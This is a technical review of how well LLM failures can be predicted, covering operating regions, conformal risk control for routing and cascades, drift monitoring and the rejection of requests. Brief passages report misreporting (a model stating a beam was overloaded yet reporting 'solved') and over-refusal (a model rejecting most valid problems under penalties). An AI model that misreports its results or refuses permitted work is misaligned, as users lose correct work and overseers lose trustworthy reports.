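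Suppose a weaker model gets only six of the ten right, but its predictor gives those six the highest estimates. Its region at a 10% tolerance is 60%, larger than the stronger model's. At 20% both regions are 70%, with the weaker model getting six of its seven requests right, or 86%. At 30% the stronger model's region is 100% and the weaker model's is only 80%. Which model is better therefore depends on the error rate the operator can tolerate.

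Zhou and colleagues also suggest using the area under the curve, which doesn't require choosing a tolerance. Averaging the accuracy column gives an area of about 0.87 for the stronger model and 0.89 for the weaker one. The area is convenient for ranking many systems, but an operator with a 30% tolerance would choose the wrong model by relying on it.

Other researchers plot the same information as a risk-coverage curve, where risk is the error rate on accepted requests and coverage is the share of requests accepted. Yang and colleagues trace this formulation to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

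Ten requests are far too few for a real decision. The first four answers in the table are all correct, but a model that fails 20% of the time would get four in a row right 41% of the time. Choosing the best-looking point on the curve makes the result even less reliable, so some methods set the threshold with a statistical guarantee.

### What PredictaBoard found

Pacchiardi and colleagues used these curves to compare 492 pairs, matching each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors based on text embeddings. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on another part, then on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks not used in training.

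The assessors were weak. Even on MMLU-Pro, only a few pairs had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs still had sizeable regions when the required accuracy was 80%, but the regions shrank sharply at 90% and almost disappeared above 95%. The regions were smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, where different pairs did best. That test did not include GPT-4o, which may explain part of the decline among the best pairs.

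The table shows why the regions shrink so quickly. It gives the calculated share of requests that a model can accept if it gets 70% of requests right and the predictor's scores for successes and for failures follow two normal distributions with the same spread.

| Predictor's AUROC | 80% accuracy required | 90% required | 95% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60% | 13% | 1% |
| 0.84 | 82% | 53% | 30% |

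At an AUROC of 0.70, many failures score as high as typical successes, so the operator has to reject nearly every request to reach 95% accuracy. An AUROC of 0.84, which ADeLe's assessors reached on familiar data, would allow a much larger operating region. But ADeLe's tests mixed many kinds of task, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The size of a region also depends on the model's accuracy. A model that gets 92% of a benchmark right has a region of 100% at a 10% error tolerance, even without a predictor. According to PredictaBoard's project page, the best pairs consistently include models with high average accuracy. The published regions therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models, many of which would do far better on the same questions. For those models, the difficult cases are stricter tolerances and harder requests, where accuracy alone is not enough.

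### Results from newer models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on how well models recognise their failures. It tested agents based on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The agents rated their own confidence after each task, so these ratings are not advance predictions. An agent should have more information to judge by after finishing a task than before starting it.

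Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Their ability to rank successes above failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Better ranking would have been more useful for an operating region, because an operator can often correct poor calibration with graded results but can't fix a poor ranking that way.

Grading errors can make an agent look less predictable than it is, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier research had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. Almost all the agents were more predictable on these tasks than on the full set, and calibration improved most.

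Rabanser and colleagues also ran every task five times and measured how consistent the results were:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

Here, T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five contributes only 0.36. All the models had low consistency. Low consistency limits the operating region for any predictor, because if an agent's true chance of success on a task is 80%, no accurate predictor can put that task in a region with τ = 0.9.

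Many of the models were also sensitive to wording. If an agent can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan", its operating region includes one request and excludes another that means the same thing. A user could not be expected to know which requests fall inside the region.

### Is a weaker but more predictable model better?

A model that always fails is predictable, so predictability can't be the only goal. Simple behaviour also doesn't guarantee that a model's success is predictable. Zhou and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that should sort complaints into five departments but sends them all to the same one, which is correct for 15% of them. Its output is easy to predict, but predicting when it will be right requires working out which complaints belong in that department, which is the original task.

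They also define predictability as the chance that the best predictor correctly anticipates success or failure, and give a program that picks departments at random a predictability of 20%. This figure must be too low, because the program is wrong four times out of five, so a predictor that always forecasts failure is right 80% of the time. The predictably valid region is a better measure here, because a program that is right at random a fifth of the time has no such region at any reasonable tolerance, however predictable its failures are.

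The argument for predictability is that people can plan around failures they expect. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system with foreseeable failures to one that fails less often but without warning. They add that an agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable when it acts alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru, an entry in the Animal AI Olympics, could be a better choice than Sparklemotion, another entry that was more accurate but much less predictable.

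The answer depends on what a failure costs and what else the operator can do. In the table, the clinic's weaker model gets 80% of lists right and a perfect predictor identifies the 20% it gets wrong, while the stronger models' failures cannot be predicted. The pharmacist still costs $2 per list, and the cost of running the models is negligible. Each figure is the lowest expected cost per request.

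| Loss from a wrong list | Weaker model, 80% right | Stronger model, 90% right | Stronger model, 97% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.09 |
| $10 | $0.40 | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| $100 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

When a mistake costs $100, the clinic would have to send every list to the pharmacist if it used either of the stronger models, while the weaker model can still handle 80% of them safely. When a mistake costs $3, both stronger models are cheaper. If there is no pharmacist, and a patient whose request is declined is as badly off as one with a wrong list, the clinic should use the most accurate model.

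This comparison strongly favours the weaker model because it assumes a perfect predictor. Suppose instead that the predictor sends 25 of every 100 lists to the pharmacist and catches 15 of the 20 failures. Its AUROC is then 0.81, clearly better than that of any pair in PredictaBoard. The pharmacist costs $50 and the five remaining mistakes cost $10 each, so the average is $1.00 per request, the same as for the unpredictable model that is right 90% of the time. If each mistake cost $100, the clinic would do better to send every list to the pharmacist. Giving up ten points of accuracy therefore makes sense only with an excellent predictor, and PredictaBoard's results suggest that simple text-based assessors are not good enough.

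Predictability can also change after the clinic has chosen a model. It depends on the available assessors, so a better assessor could remove the weaker model's advantage while that model remained less accurate. An existing assessor may become less accurate when requests are unfamiliar. The clinic should compare the models on its own recent notes, at its own error tolerance, and repeat the comparison when the notes or the assessors change.

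Developers may be able to avoid some of this trade-off. Zhou and colleagues propose penalising errors on easy tasks more heavily during training, so that models fail mostly where people expect them to. They also propose teaching models to abstain from tasks beyond their abilities. If the first approach only moved errors from easy requests to hard ones, average accuracy would stay the same but the operating region could grow, as if car F had become car A.

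## Statistical guarantees for accepted and routed requests

An operating region is defined by predictions that may be wrong, so an operator has to test it on graded requests before relying on it. The number of graded requests limits how low an error rate the test can support.

### How many clean results are enough

Suppose the clinic's model makes no mistakes on 300 accepted notes. Its true error rate could still be above zero, but if it were 1%, the chance of 300 correct lists in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The clinic can therefore have 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit e after n independent requests without a mistake is the solution of

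(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is close to 3/n. Supporting an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a mistake.

One mistake among the 300 notes raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the clinic would need about 475 notes in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula, gives the limit for any number of mistakes. Only accepted notes count, so if the threshold accepts 60% of notes, the clinic has to grade 500 to get 300 accepted notes.

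*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that the same bound holds for a routing rule with two thresholds if the operator fixes both before the test. Whether the system accepts a request then depends only on that request's own scores, so the mistakes on accepted requests are still independent and equally likely.

### Choosing a threshold without fooling yourself

Suppose the clinic tests 20 acceptance rules, each on its own 300 notes, and every rule has a true error rate just above 1%. Each rule has about a 5% chance of showing no errors, so the chance that at least one does is more than 60%. If the clinic picks that rule and reports an error rate below 1%, it will be wrong, and the 95% confidence no longer applies. Different thresholds on the same predictor accept many of the same notes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

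The simplest fix is to choose the threshold on one set of notes and test it on another. If the clinic has only one set, it can use a stricter test for each candidate threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false pass by the number of candidates, so with 20 candidates, each candidate needs about 600 clean notes to pass instead of 300.

Fixed-sequence testing usually wastes less data. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the operator puts the thresholds in order before looking at the results, for example from strictest to loosest, then tests each one with the full 5% allowance and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the experiments in *Learn then Test*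 (2021), this approach was much better than Bonferroni at finding usable thresholds. The sequence should start with a threshold that accepts a few hundred notes, because a stricter one may accept too few to pass even if none of them contains a mistake, and that failure would end the testing.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, chooses the threshold and provides a guarantee in one calculation:

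1. Define a loss for each request, with a maximum of B, that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. For the clinic, the loss is 1 if the model receives the note and makes a mistake, and 0 otherwise, so B is 1.
2. Collect n graded requests that played no part in training the predictor. These are the calibration set.
3. For each possible threshold τ, add up the losses Lᵢ(τ) on the calibration set.
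4. Use the least strict τ for which (Σᵢ Lᵢ(τ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest average loss the clinic will tolerate.

The expected loss on the next request is then at most α:

E[Lₙ₊₁(τ̂)] ≤ α,

where τ̂ is the chosen threshold. With 999 calibration notes and α = 2%, the condition in step 4 is (mistakes + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.02, so the threshold may let through at most 19 mistakes. The extra 1 stands for an imaginary note with the worst possible result.

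The method assumes that calibration and live notes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the clinic also knew the result for the next note, it could choose the least strict threshold with an average loss of at most 2% over all 1,000 notes. The next note is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss would be at most 2%. Since the clinic doesn't know that result, it sets the real threshold as if the next note had the largest possible loss. The real threshold is therefore at least as strict, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most 2%.

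The method isn't overly cautious either. Under mild conditions, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which here is 1.8%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the expectation averages over both the next request and the choice of calibration set. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a threshold with an expected loss above α. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a single calibration score sets the threshold and the target error rate is 50%. If that score is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate is 90%.

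The 95% confidence bound protects against most unlucky calibration sets, but it needs more data than conformal risk control. With α = 0.1%, conformal risk control needs at least 999 calibration notes, because 1/(n + 1) can't exceed α. The confidence bound needs about 3,000 accepted notes without a mistake.

### Errors among all requests and among accepted ones

The clinic's loss above counts mistakes as a share of all notes, including those it sends to the pharmacist. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts ten requests out of 100 and gets two wrong. Its error rate is 2% among all requests but 20% among accepted ones, and the second rate is the one that would matter to a patient whose list came from the model.

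Ordinary conformal risk control can't be applied directly to the error rate among accepted requests, because that rate sometimes rises when a stricter threshold removes correct answers. In the earlier example with ten requests, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 lowered accuracy from 86% to 80%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can increase in this way, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee for stable procedures, where leaving out one calibration request has little effect on the result.

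Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, control the error rate among accepted answers more directly. They use the loosest threshold for which

mistakes + 1 ≤ α × accepted requests

on the calibration set. With α = 5%, the model may make at most four mistakes on 100 accepted requests. If no threshold qualifies, the system rejects everything. With two models, they set both thresholds together. The first model answers if its uncertainty is low enough, otherwise the second gets a chance, and if that one is also too uncertain, the system abstains.

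LEC accepted up to 9% more correct answers than methods based on confidence bounds. Part of this advantage comes from a weaker guarantee, since LEC's error limit also holds only on average over calibration sets.

### Calling several models at once

*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to a router that can call several models for one request. The router scores every model, and RACER calls all that pass a calibrated threshold and combines their answers by a vote. The loss is 1 if none of the selected models would answer correctly. With a target loss of 10%, at least one selected model should be right on at least 90% of requests.

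RACER can also abstain. It adds to the pool an imaginary model that counts as correct when every real model fails. If the selected set contains both this model and some real ones, the system still returns an answer from the real ones. A request can therefore count as a success under the guarantee even though the system's answer is wrong.

Hao and colleagues tested RACER with seven open models, three existing routers and four benchmarks. It made up to 58.6% fewer calls than running all seven models, and it improved one router's average accuracy by 3.6 points. But without RACER, that router had the same accuracy as a single model on all four benchmarks, so it was apparently sending every request to that model. RACER improved the best router by only 1.2 points, from 60.9% to 62.1%, and needed extra calls to do it.

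Several good models may be little better than one if they fail on the same requests. Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026) address this in *CopRoute*. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 requests right. Model B gets 78 right, but only two of those are requests that A fails. Model C gets 60 right, including 15 that A fails. CopRoute puts C second because C gets more of A's failed requests right than B does.

For each new request, CopRoute goes down this list and multiplies the models' predicted chances of failure until the estimated chance that all of them fail falls below a cutoff set by conformal risk control. On ten datasets, CopRoute needed a median of 24% fewer calls than RACER for the same target, and up to 79% fewer. Almost all the gain came from the order of the models. A more elaborate stopping rule, which corrected for shared failures, usually made no difference.

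The table shows results on MMLU with a pool of eleven models and a 10% target.

| Policy | Calls per request | Accuracy of final answer | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopRoute | 2.99 | 81.0% | $1.90 |
| RACER | 5.64 | 80.2% | $3.55 |
| Every model | 11 | 80.2% | $4.47 |
| Best single model | 1 | 81.4% | $1.43 |

The best single model was cheaper and more accurate than either routing method, but it can't meet the 10% target because it is wrong on 18.6% of requests. CopRoute meets the target, but its final answers are wrong about as often as the single model's, because the guarantee only covers whether the set contains a correct answer. As with cascades, such a set is valuable for code with good tests, but the clinic would still need a pharmacist to decide which of three drug lists is right.

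### Guarantees for cascades

Sun and colleagues extend conformal risk control to cascades with several stages. Each request can be accepted at only one stage, so the system's error rate is the sum of the stages' error rates, where each rate is the share of all requests that are accepted and answered wrongly. The operator divides the allowed error rate among the stages and tests each stage on separate data. For example, a stage that accepts one wrong answer in n test requests passes if 2/(n + 1) is no higher than its allowed rate. The operator deploys the cascade only if every stage passes.

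This makes failures easier to diagnose. On MMLU, with a total budget of 30%, the first model used almost twice its share, the second used more than two and a half times its share, and the third passed.

The test cascade had three models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters. The main comparison used a budget of 45%, and the table also shows the smallest budget that passed. Costs are relative to an ordinary router.

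| Test | Smallest budget that passed | Cascade: accuracy (cost) | Middle model alone: accuracy (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35% | 83.3% (1.29) | 85.0% (1.10) |
| GSM8K | 30% | 75.3% (1.11) | 86.7% (1.05) |
| HellaSwag | 40% | 65.0% (1.11) | 69.3% (1.07) |

The middle model was more accurate and cheaper on every test. Its error rates were 15%, 13% and 31%, so it would probably have met stricter error budgets by itself. Also, when every stage rejects a request, the cascade still returns the answer with the highest confidence, but the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in that answer. This happened on only three of the 900 test requests, but a cascade with very strict thresholds could meet any error budget and still return many wrong answers.

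### Switching to a thinking mode

In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a fast model by default and switch to a slower one only as often as needed to meet an error target. In their test on MMLU-Pro, the fast model was Qwen3-4B and the fallback was Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering. Two classifiers use both models' activations to estimate how much switching would reduce the chance of error, and a calibrated threshold determines when to switch. The table compares this method with switching at random often enough to reach the same error rate.

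| Target error rate | Requests switched | Requests switched at random | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 91% | 12% |
| 30% | 48% | 63% | 19% |
| 35% | 25% | 36% | 18% |

The method met its targets in this test, but the theory doesn't fully guarantee that it will. The larger model is wrong 23.4% of the time, so switching to it can replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the loss may increase as the system switches more often. When such an increase is possible, the proof allows the loss to slightly exceed the target and requires further conditions, which Joshi and colleagues did not verify.

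The ordinary guarantee holds again if the fallback is always safe, like a pharmacist who never makes mistakes. In an experiment on chest X-rays, the fallback was to order additional tests, which never counted as a serious mistake. Using it in 6% of cases lowered the rate of serious mistakes from 4% to 2%.

### When almost nothing can be accepted

No calibration method can make a poor model reliable without rejecting many of its requests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a model's error rate on all requests is μ and the limit among accepted requests is α, the share it must reject is at least

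(μ − α)/(1 − α).

The strong model is wrong on 30% of the clinic's hardest notes. To get the error rate among accepted notes down to 5%, the clinic would have to reject at least 26% of these notes (0.25/0.95), and 26% is enough only if the model would get every rejected note wrong. In the earlier calculation for a model that is right 70% of the time, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.70 left only 1% of requests accepted at this error rate, so a guarantee can be valid but almost useless.

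Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target, using six open models and error targets of up to 20%. The best of three statistical methods certified 80 of them, or 11%. Data extraction in JSON format, where the models' average error was about 3%, passed certification without any requests being rejected. No combination passed on NQ Open, a set of factual questions with an average error of 80%. None of the certified combinations exceeded its error target on the main test data.

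The 11% may understate what is possible. Kotte's procedure started with strict thresholds, which could accept as few as 20 outputs, and stopped at the first failure. With the simplest of the three methods, 20 outputs without an error are only enough to show that the error rate is below 27%. A combination could therefore fail at a strict threshold before the procedure reached a looser one that would have passed.

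### Averages and subgroups

These guarantees limit the average error rate, so the model can still do badly on a particular group of requests. For example, the region can meet a 5% limit even if the model is wrong on 60% of accepted notes with a hidden allergy, as long as such notes are rare.

Separate thresholds help only with groups the clinic can recognise in advance, and setting a threshold for a rare group requires a lot of data. If a condition appears in 1% of notes, finding 300 examples takes about 30,000 notes.

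### When the requests change

New kinds of request break the assumption of exchangeability. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* shows that the average error can then exceed its target by as much as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old mix of requests and under the new one. If a new hospital department sends 10% of the clinic's notes, in a format that the calibration set never included, an average error limited to 2% could rise to almost 12%. A small sample of new requests is not enough to prove that this distance is small.

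Real changes can be much larger. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and used the threshold on another, the error rate exceeded its 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a probe that judges whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time with its old threshold and 87% with a new one. The ranking from the probe's scores was still useful, but finding the new threshold required labelled examples.

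One response is to adjust the threshold continuously, making it stricter after mistakes and looser after successes. In Kotte's tests, this reduced violations under gradual changes from 15 of 25 cases to one. It failed on 14 of 16 dataset switches, the same number as a fixed threshold.

Kotte also proves that no method can guarantee its error limit under arbitrary changes if it only has results for accepted requests. A monitor with results for every request had no violations in the 16 cases. The clinic could get the missing results by running the model in the background on notes it sends to the pharmacist and comparing the model's list with the pharmacist's. This would require an extra run for each rejected note.

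### When the model changes

A model can change without the operator knowing. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users but is not publicly disclosed. The definition includes a new routing policy or safety classifier, even if the model stays the same.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between runs, so they used a statistical test to detect changes in the averages. Services from the provider Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year each, and those from Chutes about 0.8 times.

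In controlled tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter provide the necessary probabilities, and detecting a change doesn't establish whether the model has become worse at drug lists.

Even a planned change requires a new threshold. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a document-retrieval system in which engineers replaced a model with a weaker one. With the old model's threshold, the system missed 15.4% of what it should have found. With a threshold calibrated for the new model, it missed 8.9%.

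### Monitoring and recalibration

The clinic could grade a random sample of accepted notes every week and test whether the error rate has risen. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even if the error rate never rises. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) instead uses an anytime-valid monitor, which limits the total chance of a false alarm however long it runs.

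A simple version for the clinic starts with a score of 1. For a 2% error limit, it multiplies the score by 0.98 after each correct list and by 1.98 after each mistake. If the error rate is 2%, the expected change is zero, since 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 1.98 = 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the clinic can treat 20 as an alarm. If the error rate were 10% from the start, the alarm would typically go off after about 60 graded notes. After a long period without mistakes, the score is very low, so a later problem takes longer to detect.

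Farran's monitor checks whether a model's probabilities are still calibrated, so it can raise an alarm about a harmless change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tests whether the average loss has risen too far above its normal level, which is closer to what the clinic needs to know.

A monitor can miss subtle changes, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the old guarantee still holds. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends using monitoring to trigger reassessment. After an alarm, the clinic could send every note to the pharmacist while it grades a new sample and calculates a new threshold. For a 2% limit, conformal risk control needs at least 49 new notes, and a 95% confidence bound needs 149 accepted ones without a mistake.

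The predictor may not need retraining for a new dataset. When Kasa and colleagues moved CopRoute to a different dataset, keeping the old cutoff raised the error rate, but recalibrating it restored the guarantee every time, even with the old order of models. This required up to 43 more calls per request.

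## Rejecting requests because failure is expected

Rejecting a request in advance saves money only if the predictor is much cheaper to run than the model. *Reject Before You Run* was apparently the first study to show this with large language models. In it, Zhou and colleagues predicted GPT-3's failures with an assessor that makes only about 1,450 simple comparisons per request.

### Predicting GPT-3's failures

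The requests came from 119 tasks that required converting data into a standard format. Each prompt gave GPT-3 up to ten worked examples and then an item to convert. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Zhou and colleagues used results from four sizes of GPT-3, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

The assessor was a random forest of 100 trees. Its inputs were 54 yes-or-no features for each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether the text contains an @ sign or starts with a digit, along with the model's size and family and the number of examples. Its training data included results from 22 Google models. The same item often appeared many times, with different models and numbers of examples, so Zhou and colleagues put all versions of an item in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the assessor could have learned from one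 model's failure on an item to predict that another model would fail it too.

They then rejected requests using the 1% threshold described earlier. GPT-3 had already answered all the test requests, so they knew which answer each rejection would have prevented. The table shows the results per 100 requests.

| | GPT-3 right | GPT-3 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.9 | 20.6 | 21.5 |
| Accepted | 54.3 | 24.2 | 78.5 |
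| All requests | 55.2 | 44.8 | 100 |

The rule avoids 20.6 of the 44.8 failures, or 46%. It loses 0.9 of the 55.2 correct answers, or 1.6% (Zhou and colleagues give about 1.5%). Accuracy on the accepted requests is 69.2% (54.3/78.5), up from 55.2% on all requests. Rejecting the same number of requests at random would have lost about 12 correct answers and left accuracy unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues treat the share of requests rejected as roughly the share of computation saved, but the real saving is probably smaller. GPT-3 failed more often in its smaller versions and when the prompt had few examples, so the rejected requests probably needed less computation than average. The data was also split by item rather than by kind of task, so the result applies to familiar kinds of task.

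GPT-3's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, predicted success slightly better than the assessor did. Its Brier score was 0.110, against 0.135 for the assessor. Lower is better, and always forecasting the average success rate would score about 0.25. For the largest GPT-3, the scores were 0.096 and 0.125. About three quarters of the overall difference came from calibration. But GPT-3's confidence is available only after it has written an answer, so a system can't use it to avoid running the model.

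### Letting a cheap model reject

A cascade can use a cheap model's confidence to avoid the cost of running an expensive one. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, gave each model two confidence thresholds. The system returns the cheap model's answer if its confidence is above the upper threshold, passes the request to the next model if it is between the two, and rejects the request at once if it is below the lower one.

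This works because models tend to fail on the same requests. That overlap limits what a router can gain, but it also makes a cheap model's low confidence evidence that the expensive model would also have low confidence. Suppose the expensive model would reject 30% of requests, the cheap model rejects a fifth of these early, and the expensive model would have agreed with 80% of all the early rejections. The cheap model then rejects 7.5% of all requests early, including some that the expensive model would have answered (1.5% of all requests). If the cheap model costs a tenth as much per request, the total cost falls by 6.75%.

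Zellinger and colleagues compared early abstention with abstention only at the last model, using 16 pairs of models and six benchmarks. On average, early abstention cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, but raised the share of requests rejected by 4.1 percentage points. A combined loss, which weighs errors, cost and rejections, fell by 2.2% on average but rose by 2.0% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

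The 5% is a relative reduction, from about 13.7 wrong answers per 100 requests to 13.0. Because the system rejected four more requests per 100, it also returned about 3.4 fewer correct answers. This is worthwhile only if rejections carry a low penalty, and the gains were indeed concentrated in settings where this was true and running costs mattered.

The clinic is in the opposite position, because a rejected note costs $2.00 of a pharmacist's time and the strong model costs only $0.20. Suppose a free check rejects some of the strong model's lists, and 3% of the lists it accepts are wrong, at $10 each. An accepted list then saves the clinic $1.70 on average, before the cost of the model. Skipping the strong model saves money only if the chance that the check would accept its list is below 0.20/1.70, or about 12%. If early rejections are right 80% of the time, that chance is 20%, so skipping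 the model loses money.

### Deciding whether more reasoning is worth buying

Many models can either answer quickly or reason at length first, so a service can also decline only the longer run. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) describes GainRouter, a small classifier that makes this choice. It is trained on the results of running a fast and a slow model on the same questions. An example is positive if only the slow model succeeds and negative if the fast one does. The training leaves out questions that both models fail, which makes sense for choosing between them. But a rule for rejecting requests needs those examples, and without them GainRouter never learns to recognise requests that neither model can answer.

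Longer reasoning helps most on requests of medium difficulty. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that models were nearly perfect on easy date calculations without longer reasoning, and that it helped on the hardest ones, but accuracy there levelled off at about 50%. Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-OSS-20B's confidence about a fact was low at first but rose as it reasoned, and it gave a wrong answer.

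Another way to spend more is to make several attempts and keep a correct one, if a check can recognise it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the gain from adding one more to the k attempts already planned as

p(1 − p)ᵏ,

the chance that the first k attempts all fail and the next one succeeds.

| Chance of success per attempt | Gain from first attempt | From second | From third |
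|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If a correct program is worth $1 and an attempt costs $0.20, the service should plan one attempt for the first request and two for the second, and reject the third.

Agents may work on a task for a long time, so a service can also stop a run partway through. *StopLoss* (2026) trained a small monitor to end coding runs that look likely to fail. On one set of tasks, it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successful runs. On a more expensive set, it saved up to 31%, or 48% with a different small model as the monitor. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that if a monitor only recognises that a task is hard, rejecting the task in advance is better than stopping after 20,000 tokens, because it saves those tokens too.

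### Do models decline when failure costs them?

A model could also reject requests itself. Barkan and colleagues found that the models they tested were overconfident about their own success, and they also tested whether a penalty for failure makes models more selective. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

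Half of the contracts were tasks that every model had solved in earlier tests, and half were tasks that every model had failed. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that chose perfectly would earn $0.50 per contract. The models were also instructed to decline when they were not confident and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

Even so, results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its average profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Profits also rose considerably for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model despite being larger.

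The successful models didn't become much better at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. They mostly declined more often, which made use of a ranking that was already better than chance. For example, a model that accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't earns 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30) = $0.20 per contract, even if it ranks the tasks no better than when it accepted them all.

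Every model's decisions were approximately rational given its own forecasts. Each accepted contracts when its predicted chance of success was above a fairly consistent threshold, and all were somewhat risk-averse. The losses came from forecasts that were too high and that stayed above 50% on average even after repeated failures. A penalty for failure is therefore not enough to prevent losses if a model's forecasts are inaccurate. The models could not reason before deciding, and newer ones may do better, but real requests include many borderline tasks, which are harder to judge than tasks that every model solves or every model fails.

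### How the wording changes what a model rejects

Some requests will fail because they have no valid answer. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some problems were flawed because the load was more than the beam could carry or the disk would burst before reaching the stated speed. The models had to return several quantities and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

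The best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 flawed problems and none of the 70 valid ones. The older Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of the 20 flawed beam problems in the main test, although it calculated the collapse load accurately when asked for it separately. In some replies, it stated that the load was too high but still reported "solved".

Yang and Wang then changed the reporting rule but kept the beams the same. Under the original rule, the model had to report "cannot solve" if it could not give a valid answer. Under a reworded rule, it had to do so if any requested quantity had no valid value. In a third version, it reported a separate status for each quantity, since three of the four were still valid for an overloaded beam. Opus 5 rejected 3 of the 20 flawed beams under the original rule, 10 under the reworded one and 14 with separate statuses, and it never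 rejected a valid beam.

However, separate statuses did not consistently help on new designs. Asking only whether the stated load or speed was possible was more reliable. Opus 5 then rejected all 40 new flawed designs and none of the valid ones, though it had accepted 21 of the same 40 when asked for full answers under the reworded rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash also made no mistakes on the new beams when asked only this question. A service could therefore ask about feasibility first, though this would require an extra call. Yang and Wang recommend testing whether this check adds any benefit in practice.

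Penalties had mixed effects here too. When a correct answer scored one point, "cannot solve" scored zero and a wrong answer lost nine, Claude Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 flawed disks to rejecting all 18, with no false alarms. But Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of the 20 valid beams. So a rise in rejections alone doesn't prove that a model has become better at spotting flaws.

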